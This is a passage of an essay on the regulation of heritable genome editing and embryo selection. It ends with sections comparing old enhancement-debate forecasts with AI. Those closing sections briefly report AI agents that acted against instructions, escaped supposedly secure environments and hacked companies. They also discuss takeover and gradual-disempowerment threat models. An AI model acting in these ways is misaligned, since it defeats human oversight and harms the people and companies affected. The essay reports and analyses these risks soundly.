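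The President's Council on Bioethics analysed enhancement at length in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) but recommended no law against it. The Obama administration disbanded the council in June 2009, and a spokesman said the president wanted a body that would offer practical policy options. The commission that replaced it returned to enhancement in 2015, in a report on neuroscience. The report recommended research into drugs and devices that improve healthy brains. Its main concern about cognitive enhancement was that some people might not get it, so it also recommended fair access to any drugs and devices that worked.

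### Choosing embryos by score

American parents can now buy a weak form of the genetic enhancement that the philosophers argued about. Ghirardi, Van Hootegem and Harden (2026) write in *Nature Human Behaviour* that screening embryos for behavioural traits "is no longer speculative", because anyone having IVF in the United States can pay for it. In this polygenic screening, a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to give the embryo a score for, say, heart disease or height. Some companies, such as Orchid, market the tests mainly as a way to have healthier children (Harris 2025, *The Baby Blueprint*). In 2025 another company, Nucleus Genomics, began offering comparisons of embryos' predicted IQ.

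The gain is small. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score explains 5% of the differences in IQ between people, its correlation with IQ is about 0.22. The standard deviation of scores among one couple's embryos is about 0.71 times that in the population. The highest-scoring of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the couple's mean. Multiplying 15, 0.22, 0.71 and 1.16 gives a gain of about 2.8 points. A score that explained three times as much would raise the gain to just under five points. Parents with only two usable embryos would get about half of either figure.

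No federal law limits the traits that American parents may select. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the HFEA has approved, and may not select a child's sex for social reasons. Habermas's argument against designing children applies to selection too, so the absence of a federal limit is good evidence that Congress never accepted his argument. Congress did not consider the gains too risky either, and most of its members have never had to vote on the matter.

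### The rules against heritable change

The oldest international rule is Article 13 of the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, the Oviedo Convention, which governments signed in April 1997. It permits a change to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendant. It therefore forbids heritable changes for any purpose, including curing disease. It also bans genetic enhancement even when the change cannot be inherited, so an athlete who had a gene added to his muscle cells to make them stronger would break the rule. About thirty states have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany have joined neither the convention nor its protocol on cloning.

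Article 13 gives no reason, but Article 1 of the convention commits states to protect the dignity and identity of all human beings. The convention's explanatory report says that misuse of genetics could endanger the species as well as the individual, and that the ultimate fear was the deliberate production of people with chosen characteristics.

Congress acted later and less directly. In December 2015 it added a rider to the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve any clinical trial of a new drug or biological product. The rider bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. The law then treats the application as never received, so researchers cannot get permission for the trial, and running it without permission was already illegal.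 The rider itself carries no prison sentence.

The rider expires with each budget, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Despite its yearly expiry, the rider differs from a precautionary moratorium, which needs somebody to examine the evidence. The rider bars the agency best placed to do so from looking at any. The agency would have to treat an application with flawless results in monkeys the same as one with no results.

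Of these cases, only Britain's legislature loosened its rule. The 1990 Act, as amended in 2008, lets clinics transfer only embryos whose DNA has not been altered, but it also allowed ministers to propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry 37 genes of their own that children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can kill a child in infancy. In mitochondrial donation, a doctor moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or just after fertilisation, into a donor's egg whose nucleus has been removed. The child gets well over 99% of her DNA from her parents and the rest from the donor, and a daughter will pass the donor's DNA on to any children she has.

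The Commons approved the exception in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. Opponents said that it broke the rule against heritable change, and some members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had already declared the technique incompatible with human dignity. The government replied that the technique replaces faulty mitochondria and leaves the nuclear DNA alone, so it is not genetic modification. That reply depended partly on how the government defined genetic modification, since descendants do inherit the replacement mitochondria. Parliament also required clinics to hold a licence and the HFEA to approve each patient separately. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births.

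*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had some relevant policy. Seventy-five of the 96 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, though five of those allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. Most of the 96 had no specific policy on germline editing in laboratory research, while 23 prohibited it and 11 expressly allowed it. The survey counted guidelines and codes as well as statutes, so the 75 prohibitions are not necessarily all criminal laws.

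As of November 2026, no country had a law expressly permitting heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. The council says that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act ever authorised the practice. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's ban on reproductive cloning also covers heritable editing.

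### CRISPR and He Jiankui

When governments signed the Oviedo Convention, nobody could edit a human embryo with any precision. CRISPR, which researchers developed in 2012 and 2013, made precise editing feasible. A short piece of RNA guides a protein called Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, and the protein cuts both strands. The cell then rejoins the ends, often losing or adding a few letters and so disabling the gene. If the researcher has supplied a replacement sequence, the cell can copy that in instead.

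In 2015 Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. The US National Academies took a more permissive position in February 2017, giving what MIT Technology Review called "qualified support" to making gene-edited babies.

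In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. A third child with edited genes was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics already had a reliable way of preparing sperm to avoid passing the virus on, so the girls were not at particular risk. One of them kept a working copy of the gene and was probably not protected. He Jiankui has said that the children are healthy, but *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Foong's summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, reports that nobody has verified this.

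*A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025) reports that scientists condemned the experiment as premature and that some also called the change an enhancement. That label is debatable, since vaccines also make healthy children resistant to infection and few people call them enhancements. But by the definition used in most of the philosophical debate, the experiment was about as close to genetic enhancement as anyone had come, because He had altered healthy embryos to give them a trait that most people lack.

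He Jiankui was the first person to alter the human germline on purpose. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade this, but they carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, after finding that he had no medical licence and that his team had forged ethics documents. The offence was not specific to gene editing. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

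The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he would also make edited babies, but he is not known to have done so. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, published in Biopolitical Times by a campaign group opposed to heritable editing, said in mid-2025 that no further edited babies were known to have been born. It also reported that He Jiankui wanted to open a laboratory in the United States but could not leave China because the government had taken his passport.

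### Two calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They included two of the inventors of CRISPR editing and Paul Berg, who had led the pause on recombinant DNA in 1974. They proposed that countries permit no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, and determined that the use was justified and that its citizens broadly supported it. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

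No government or international body adopted the 2019 moratorium proposal, and its suggested five years ran out in 2024. But existing national bans already forbade more than the moratorium would have, and they had no end date. In July 2024, China's science ministry issued a guideline that called any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not permitted". Wei (2024), in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*, quotes the guideline's conditions for reconsidering. Researchers must understand and weigh the benefits, risks and alternatives, resolve the safety problems and show broad social consensus. These conditions are close to those in the 2019 proposal, but the guideline doesn't include a five-year period.

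In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy, two scientific societies and an industry group, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Their interest was commercial as well as scientific. Their members develop treatments that change only the patient's own cells, and the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* warns that private ventures in embryo editing could damage public trust in the whole field. That interest doesn't make the warning wrong, and it gave them a reason to stress the risks, whereas scientists are usually suspected of playing risks down so that they can work freely.

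The ten-year halt is twice as long as the one suggested earlier. The new evidence had mostly been bad, which was a reason to lengthen the halt rather than shorten it. In 2020 Columbia University reported that the cell biologist Dieter Egli had found that CRISPR cuts in human embryos sometimes led to the loss of a whole chromosome. Egli doubted that anyone would have tried CRISPR in a clinic if they had known this. ISCT now wants safety data from several generations of monkeys before any human attempt. Macaques take three to five years to mature, so following two generations would take roughly ten years.

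### The Columbia embryos

In June 2026 Egli's team reported much better results with a base editor, a newer tool that combines a disabled form of Cas9, which cuts only one strand of DNA, with an enzyme that chemically changes a single letter. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the team used it on PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and on two genes for fetal haemoglobin, whose activity can ease sickle cell disease. They chose these genes because researchers had already studied them closely in ordinary cells. They did not intend any pregnancy.

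After injecting the editor as a protein, the team read the PCSK9 gene in 77 cells from 13 embryos. Both copies had the intended change in 61% of the cells, one copy had it in 23%, and neither had it in 16%. The team found no large deletions at the target sites in any of the base-edited samples. In embryos edited with ordinary CRISPR at the same sites, over a third of the tests did not detect the target sequence, probably because the cut had destroyed or rearranged it. About a third of the embryos that received the base editor as a protein after fertilisation developed for several days, but none of the 19 that received it as RNA did.

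The remaining problem was mosaicism, in which cells of the same embryo carry different edits. It affected seven of the nine embryos in which the team compared individual cells at the four-cell stage or later. Wits University explains that an edit meant to prevent liver disease will fail if the unedited cells go on to form the liver. A doctor cannot rule that out by testing, because a sample may miss the faulty cells and testing every cell would destroy the embryo.

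The claims had become more modest by the time *Nature* published the work in September. The published title no longer includes the phrase "without chromosomal alterations" (AZoLifeSciences, *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks*, 2026). Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that the edit reached every cell in some experiments, but that the editor also made unplanned changes elsewhere and large deletions still occurred, though much less often than with CRISPR. Egli said that it was "currently not possible" to use the technique safely for having children. A Cambridge-led team that edited embryos to study a gene needed for early development said that clinical use would require ethical scrutiny and broad public support (Nature Asia, 2026).

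People disagreed about whether Columbia had broken the moratorium. *Human Possibilities* (ctrlalthuman, 2026), an essay on the field, reports that the head of the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy said the work defied it. The essay concludes that a moratorium has "no teeth" and binds only people who were already careful. ISCT's definition of heritable editing does include editing embryos. But the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler, who has argued for a moratorium for years, does not want to stop laboratory work like Egli's (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler, 2026). His version is easier to defend because it lets researchers keep learning during the halt. The Columbia work produced the evidence about danger that a moratorium is supposed to wait for. The work shows that scientists ignored a request not to edit embryos, but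 it is little evidence of whether clinics would ignore a law against pregnancies.

### Companies looking for a way round

In 2025, reporters linked three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, to plans for editing embryos (Undark, 2026). The companies have responded differently to the same laws.

Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, is the most open about enhancement. Its founders once wrote about editing adults to make them smarter, and *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025) describes its aim as removing inherited disease or improving traits. Its investor materials suggested it might start trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, out of reach of American rules. Preventive says it wants only to prevent severe disease and is still doing preclinical research, but it has also looked abroad. USC's *Build-A-Baby*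 mentions the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries in the 2020 survey whose prohibitions allowed exceptions.

Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie, who had briefly been married to He Jiankui, blamed a conflict between the founders and started a successor, Origin Genomics. Origin says it will operate only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, and work on severe inherited diseases. The budget rider therefore applies to it in full. Tie told NPR in August 2025 that she wanted hers to be the company that "does this in the light" (*The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot*). By September 2026 Origin was testing its technology on cells and hoped to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to Stein (2026), *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. If it succeeds, no agency will be allowed to review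 its evidence.

Nobody is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo since He did, and the laws deserve some of the credit. But until recently the technique often severely damaged the embryo's chromosomes, so a company had little to sell. The bans on heritable editing have only just begun to stop people from doing something they want to do, as the 14-day limit began to in 2016.

### How the rules score on the test

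| Rule | Reason given in the text | Reason given by sponsors | Does it forbid safe uses? | Has it survived a weaker safety worry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Anti-Doping Code | Health, performance and the spirit of sport | The same | Yes | Largely, though the agency took caffeine off the list |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | Dignity and identity, in a general clause | Fear of designed people and danger to the species | Yes, including treatment | Not yet tested |
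| British rule on altered embryos | None | Mixed; sponsors of the exception relied on serious disease | Yes, apart from the exception | Partly, since Parliament allowed mitochondrial donation |
| US budget rider | None | Safety and ethics together | Yes | Not yet tested |
| China's guideline of 2024 | Safety, benefits, alternatives and consensus | The same | Yes, until society agrees | Not yet tested |

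Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention is the clearest success for dignity as constraint. Both the text and the drafters relied on dignity, and the article forbids even a perfectly safe edit by a couple who want to spare their child a fatal disease. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee reviewed the article in 2021, after CRISPR and He Jiankui's experiment, and decided not to change it. Editing was still dangerous then, so the decision is little evidence of whether the article would survive if editing became safe.

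The rider is harder to classify. It forbids what a rule based only on safety would permit, so safety can't be the only reason for it, but no other reason appears in its text. One possible reason is that many members of Congress want to protect embryos in general. Another is convenience, because a budget line needs no separate vote and attracts little attention.

Only Britain provides evidence of what happens to the law as a technique improves. Parliament gave up its absolute rule against heritable change after expert panels found no sign that mitochondrial donation was unsafe, and when it had families with dying children to consider. If dignity was the reason for that rule, Parliament set it aside the first time somebody stood to lose a great deal by it. Parliament still allowed the change only for serious disease, which preserved the distinction between treating disease and improving on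 health, although philosophers had criticised that distinction at least as severely as the absolute rule.

### Safety, need and what comes after

The people now defending the restrictions rely mostly on safety and medical need, although dignity remains in the treaty. In April 2015 Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, gave three reasons for refusing to fund embryo editing: it was unsafe, it changed the next generation without their consent, and it had no compelling medical use. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) cites lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved ethical and governance concerns. ISCT's statement sets out the scientific objections first, then says that heritable editing outside proper medical oversight threatens "human dignity, equity, and social justice". China's guideline concentrates on risks,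 alternatives and social agreement.

Many also object on grounds of equality. Bioethicists interviewed for NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) called the new companies a modern version of eugenics. This objection resembles Fukuyama's, and it would remain even if editing became safe. It is strongest against editing for traits like height and intelligence, and weak against removing a mutation that kills children. It applies equally to the embryo scores that American clinics already offer, which Congress has not managed to restrict.

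The argument that few couples medically need embryo editing is very strong today. When both parents carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75% chance of being free of the disease, so a clinic can usually find a healthy one. Editing would help only the rare couples whose every embryo would be affected, such as two people with sickle cell disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, concludes that the real market would be what he calls "baby improvement". KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that people whose disease has been treated by gene editing can still pass the mutation on, so the number of couples with no unaffected embryos could grow. But doctors could offer the children the treatment their parents had.

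Lack of need is a poor basis for a permanent ban. Need matters because a patient should not run a serious risk for a small benefit. As the risk falls, a smaller benefit is enough to justify it. If editing were as safe as ordinary conception, a couple would not have to show need at all, just as nobody has to show need to choose a sperm donor by height. The two main arguments for a ban today, safety and lack of need, would therefore fail at about the same time, and anyone who still wanted a ban would have to return to the arguments about equality or about making children to order.

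Reaching that point may take a very long time. Eight healthy babies after mitochondrial donation would be encouraging, but even if the procedure seriously harmed one baby in four on average, there would be about a 10% chance of eight healthy babies in a row. About 3% of all babies have a major birth defect. To detect a rise from 3% to 4% reliably, researchers would need to compare more than 5,000 edited children with as many others. If the law allowed editing only for couples who truly need it, there might never be 5,000 such children. The President's Council had argued that there was no ethical way to make cloning safe, and gene editing has a milder version of the same problem. Studies in monkeys and stem cells can supply some of the evidence, but the rest has to come from the first generation of edited children.

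According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new ways of reversing an edit weaken the case for prohibition. The precautionary argument depends heavily on harm being permanent, so it would be much weaker if a descendant could have the change undone. Reversal would be less help to a child already injured in the womb. It would also partly answer Habermas, because a daughter who disliked her parents' choice could have it reversed, though she would still have to live with the fact that they had made it.

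At the October 2026 meeting in Pretoria on South Africa's policy, the law professor Donrich Thaldar proposed treating heritable editing as part of the reproductive autonomy that the constitution protects, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. The proposal fits the idea of dignity as empowerment and reverses the burden of proof that opponents of enhancement had fought for. The meeting reached no decision, and its published conclusions include a warning that safety would not settle the ethical questions.

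Legislatures that follow Britain will probably permit editing for a few severe diseases first and keep the ban on everything else. States bound by Article 13 would have to amend or leave the convention before permitting even those edits. The American position is less stable because it depends on a rider that Congress must renew with each budget. If the rider lapsed, the FDA could judge an application on safety and effectiveness, but it would have no authority to refuse a safe and effective edit on the grounds that the edit offended human dignity.

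## What the enhancement debates said about intelligent machines, and what they missed

The enhancement debate was partly about what would happen if people created minds more capable than their own. AI companies are now trying to do that with machines instead of children, so some of the debate's forecasts can be checked against AI as well as biology. Few of the philosophers said much about machines at the time. Most of the people who did were computer scientists and transhumanists.

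### Joy's warning

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the best-known early warning in *Wired* magazine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) treats robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) as a single danger. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, so for decades only governments could build them. Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Their products might also copy themselves, so one mistake could spread.

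Joy also worried about a slower danger, which he had found in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski imagined people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually the decisions that keep society running would become too complex for anyone to follow, and people could not switch the machines off because they could no longer live without them. This would happen without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it. If people did keep control, Kaczynski expected a tiny elite to hold it and no longer need everyone else's work.

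Joy also quoted Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robot-run industries to compete in the market for energy and space until human beings could not afford to live, though governments might delay this for a long time by taxing the robots.

When Joy took his fears to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis answered that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. Hillis found that reassuring, but Kaczynski thought people would lose control in the same way, through gradual changes they got used to.

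Joy then proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work altogether, which he called relinquishment. No government adopted the idea for computing. But his hardware forecast was good. He expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A single high-end AI chip already does roughly a million times as many calculations per second as a desktop computer did in 2000, though the calculations are less precise.

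### What officials and bioethicists discussed

In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge. Its contributors expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to combine over the next two decades and make people healthier and more capable. Machines had a large part in this as aids to people. The editors looked forward to direct links between brains and computers, wearable sensors, and robots and software agents that would work on principles compatible with human goals. They listed that compatibility as an expected benefit, but whether anyone can reliably achieve it is now the main problem in AI safety.

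The President's Council on Bioethics wrote reports on cloning, stem cells, enhancement, fertility clinics, the care of old people and the definition of death, but none on AI. President Bush had asked it to advise him on biomedical science, so this omission is weak evidence of what its members thought about computers.

In the 1990s Francis Fukuyama led a study group in Washington on how computing and biotechnology would affect politics, and he concluded that biotechnology was likely to matter more. Carnegie Endowment's *The Biotechnology Revolution* (2001), a record of a lecture he gave that June, sets out his reasons. He argued that a government should decide how strictly to regulate a technology by the harm it does to outsiders, and he thought information technology did very little. He considered loss of privacy and unequal access to the internet minor compared with what biotechnology might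 do. He worried that governments would regulate biotechnology as permissively as they had the internet.

The principle was sensible, but he applied it to computing as it was in 2001. His book the following year discussed thinking machines, mainly to argue that nobody could explain how they would acquire human emotions, which he thought essential to being human. He did not ask what a very capable machine without emotions might do.

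### From transhumanism to the fear of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known defenders of enhancement, did ask that question. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and published a paper predicting superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, within the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2002 paper on ways humanity might end included a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. If asked to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. He wrote this three years before he defended posthuman dignity against Kass and Fukuyama.

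Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring superintelligence about sooner, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good. Within a few years he had decided that a mind could be extremely intelligent and want almost anything, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to making AI safe. In 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

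A bioconservative could fairly ask why someone willing to enhance human beings without waiting for certainty is so cautious about machines. One answer is that an enhanced child would still have human feelings and human parents, while a machine's goals depend on how well its makers chose and trained them. Another is that a badly edited embryo harms one child and perhaps her descendants, while Bostrom thought one badly designed superintelligence could kill everybody. Because the possible loss is so large, Stephen Gardiner's restricted precautionary principle applies better to machines than to a modest memory enhancement, provided that people would lose little by waiting. Bostrom doubted that this condition was met, since he expected superintelligence to bring enormous benefits.

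Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, under which critics must explain why the present level of a trait is the best one, is also a weak argument against caution about AI. Someone who wants to halt AI at its present level can answer that the best level is the highest one people know how to control, and that this level will rise as safety research improves. That answer may be wrong, but it explains why they prefer the present level.

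In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno pointed out that many rules covered experiments that might accidentally produce a "smart" laboratory animal, such as putting human neurons into a monkey embryo, but none covered engineering that might lead to a machine with general intelligence. He thought the machine was much more likely than the animal, and suggested a review before critical steps, like the review before a drug trial.

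Yudkowsky has since argued that people should stop building more capable AI and use the time to make humans smarter, in the hope that smarter people could solve the safety problem. Enhancement is now one of the proposed ways to save humanity, though Annas and colleagues had wanted a treaty to forbid it as a threat to the species.

### Fukuyama's second thoughts

Fukuyama revised his views more slowly. In Fasting's *Democracy and the AI Revolution*, an interview from about 2023, he still thought biotechnology might prove more important than AI. With AI, he worried mostly about fake images, targeted manipulation and state surveillance. In Walker's *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview from about 2025, he said the internet had been "a much more disruptive force than I imagined". He called general-purpose AI "really, really big" but mostly declined to predict its effects, since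 Thomas Edison could not have foreseen the uses of electricity either. He did think it worth asking whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions, and he suspected they would.

He developed that worry in a June 2025 essay. *Delegation and Destruction* (RealClearBooks) says he had come to "better appreciate the real dangers" of AI. A reader commenting at Persuasion, the magazine that published the essay, quotes its central point, that every organisation has to delegate authority and risks losing control when it does. It cannot maximise both central control and the freedom of its agents.

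Very little of this argument comes from bioethics. Fukuyama had studied the US Army for the RAND Corporation in the 1990s and learned that good generals set broad aims and leave the rest to junior officers, who can see what is happening. He later argued that how much to delegate depends on how capable the subordinates are, so economists at the Federal Reserve should have more discretion than airport security staff.

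Applying Fukuyama's rule for human subordinates to AI would mean giving the systems more authority every time they improve. The rule works at the Federal Reserve partly because the economists broadly share the institution's purposes and their superiors can dismiss them. But an AI company can make a system more capable without making it more loyal. The rule's dependence on these conditions shows why Fukuyama was right to see AI as an unusually hard case of delegation.

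The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan replied in the comments that calling AI an existential threat was "a wild exaggeration". He argued that AI systems do not want anything and cannot go rogue, and that agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were "pretty much nowhere yet". He expected agents to take ten to twenty years to mature, a forecast that was badly wrong. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) describes repeated reports of agents that acted against instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Agents can do things nobody authorised whether or not they want anything in the human sense. Kaplan also argued that malicious people will misuse AI, which is compatible with Fukuyama's argument.

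Fukuyama remained skeptical that machine intelligence could solve political problems. *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* (Fukuyama, 2025) argues that AI "can’t by itself build a new society", and he had told Walker that political judgment depends on local knowledge and lived experience. According to Prospect, his memoir of September 2026 describes nightmares about a "cascade" of failures among people who no longer know how to do without their technology. Joy had found the same danger of dependence in Kaczynski's writing.

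### Hughes and the pace of change

In 2010, Nicholas Agar warned that radical enhancement could create alien beings. He was arguing against four people, including James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026), Hughes still rejects that warning about enhanced people but accepts it about machines.

His main reason is that human enhancement is gradual. People have already adopted eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants without becoming a separate species. A woman who receives a brain implant for dementia and a gene therapy against ageing still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced people will arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. Superintelligent machines, he writes, are arriving "all at once", built for profit and opaque even to their makers. So he proposes what he calls a conservative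 immigration policy for machines, under which they would start without legal status but could gain it as they earned trust.

Gradual change is not always safe, though. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI improves in small steps. People keep some control over these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human labor. If AI does the work, both kinds of control weaken, even if no machine attempts a takeover. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, Hughes's contrast leaves out a danger of slow change.

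The contrast is also weak on the human side, because many small changes to people can add up to a large one. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* argues that the further civilisations move from present-day human beings, the less able people are to judge whether the results are good. For example, the murder of one person might mean nothing to a mind the size of a planet. That objection depends on how far people change, so it would apply even if the change took ten thousand years.

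Hughes has a point, because speed matters relative to how fast institutions can react. Embryo selection might now offer roughly three IQ points, so a family that selected in every generation would need about five generations, well over a century, to gain fifteen. Legislators would have plenty of time to notice a problem and change the law. AI companies release better models every few months, so although the machines do not really arrive all at once, they improve far faster than parliaments usually legislate.

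Hughes has a better argument that does not depend on pace. Possible machine minds vary much more than the minds evolution has produced among mammals, so people can infer less about a machine's motives from its behaviour than they can about another person's. One can add that a company can copy a machine thousands of times in an afternoon and owns the copies. These differences would justify treating machines more cautiously than enhanced people even if both changed at the same speed.

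But he weakens the case for trusting enhanced people when he says the hostile posthumans are already here and are billionaires. They have ordinary human bodies, but in his view they see their interests as separate from everyone else's. If so, shared biology does not guarantee solidarity, and an enhanced elite might behave the same way. In an earlier article, *Beyond the human race and human racism* (Hughes), he predicted that the real division would be between people who wanted wide access to enhancement and those who denied it. That prediction fits his remarks about billionaires better than it fits his claim that enhancement keeps people together.

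The immigration policy is also incomplete. A country can refuse a machine citizenship and still let it approve loans, write software and choose targets. Hughes says the democratic state must decide whether self-willed AI emerges at all, but rules about legal status cannot control that. The state would also have to limit what companies may build and what decisions people may delegate to machines.

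### Eight predictions compared

| Prediction | Author and date | In biology | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elites will buy advantages first and pull away from everyone else | Fukuyama, 2001 | Americans who can pay for IVF can buy embryo scores, but the gains are small | Over a billion people use AI, but a few companies own the best systems |
| Rivals will make restraint unworkable | Stock, early 2000s | Mostly wrong so far; most countries with a policy forbid heritable editing | Largely right; companies and governments cite rivals as a reason not to slow down |
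| People will dispute who counts as a full member of the moral community | Fukuyama, 2001 | Nobody seriously proposes different rights for edited children | People dispute whether AI systems could be conscious and deserve rights |
| Beings that people cannot understand will rule them | Agar, 2010 | No such beings exist | Developers cannot fully explain their systems; people keep formal authority but delegate more |
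| Governments will be too permissive, and industry will not regulate itself | Fukuyama, 2001 | Mostly wrong about heritable editing, which many countries banned before it worked | Largely right |
| Work will go ahead in China with fewer qualms | Fukuyama, 2001 | Right about the first edited babies, but China then tightened its law, and the best-known start-ups are American | Mostly wrong; American companies lead, with Chinese ones close behind |
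| Small groups will be able to cause mass destruction without large facilities | Joy, 2000 | More plausible as tools spread, but it has not happened | Wrong about building the best systems, more plausible about misusing them |
| A superintelligence with badly chosen goals could kill everyone | Bostrom, 2002 | Does not apply | No superintelligence or catastrophe yet, but agents have acted against instructions |

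The predictions about rivalry and weak regulation fit AI much better than biology, the field they were made about. Biology changed slowly because an edited child takes decades to grow up, the technique often damaged embryos, and medicine already had regulators who could say no. AI had none of these constraints. The head of US policy at LawAI, a legal research institute, said that the failure to contain AI agents went from a theoretical issue to an urgent one "in a matter of weeks", and that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient.

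The authors deserve only modest credit for these predictions, because most powerful technologies produce rivals and most laws come late. Fukuyama told Fasting that societies took a long time to adjust to printing, radio and television. A forecast that fits nearly every technology gives little guidance about any particular one. Bostrom's forecast was more specific, since he named both the machine and how it might go wrong, but its most important part remains untested.

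Fukuyama predicted that Asian countries would have fewer inhibitions about altering people. He argued that Christian societies draw a sharp line between human beings and the rest of nature, while many Asian traditions see a continuum. The birth of the first edited babies in China seemed to confirm his prediction, but a Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who edited them. Britain, with its long Christian history, was the first country to pass a law allowing a heritable change. Money, scientific talent and regulators seem to explain more than religion does.

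The older argument transfers least well to machines on the question of moral status. Fukuyama had based human rights on a bundle of human qualities he called Factor X. When Walker asked him about machines, he said they lacked subjective feeling, but admitted he had "no idea how you’d know" whether a machine had it. Walker suggested that a machine might win rights just by persuading enough people that it was conscious, and mentioned a Google engineer who had already been convinced. Fukuyama answered "maybe". An enhanced child would at least have human parents, which is enough to settle her moral status for almost everyone.

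### What the debates missed

The typical developer in the enhancement debate was a fertility doctor, an ambitious parent or a rogue scientist like Richard Seed. The most capable AI systems come from what Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* calls "a handful of massive private companies". Training them takes enormous data centres and a lot of money, so Joy was wrong to think knowledge alone would be enough to build one.

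His description fits biology better. Patrick (2024) warns in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* that the tools are becoming widely distributed, and Fukuyama told Fasting about a standard gene-editing laboratory that fits in a shipping container and that high-school students use in competitions. He thought nobody could monitor such work, whereas satellites and inspectors can monitor the plants that make nuclear fuel. By that reasoning, governments should find it easier to supervise the training of large AI systems than gene editing, because a large data centre is hard to hide. A finished system is easier to copy, so this advantage applies mostly before release.

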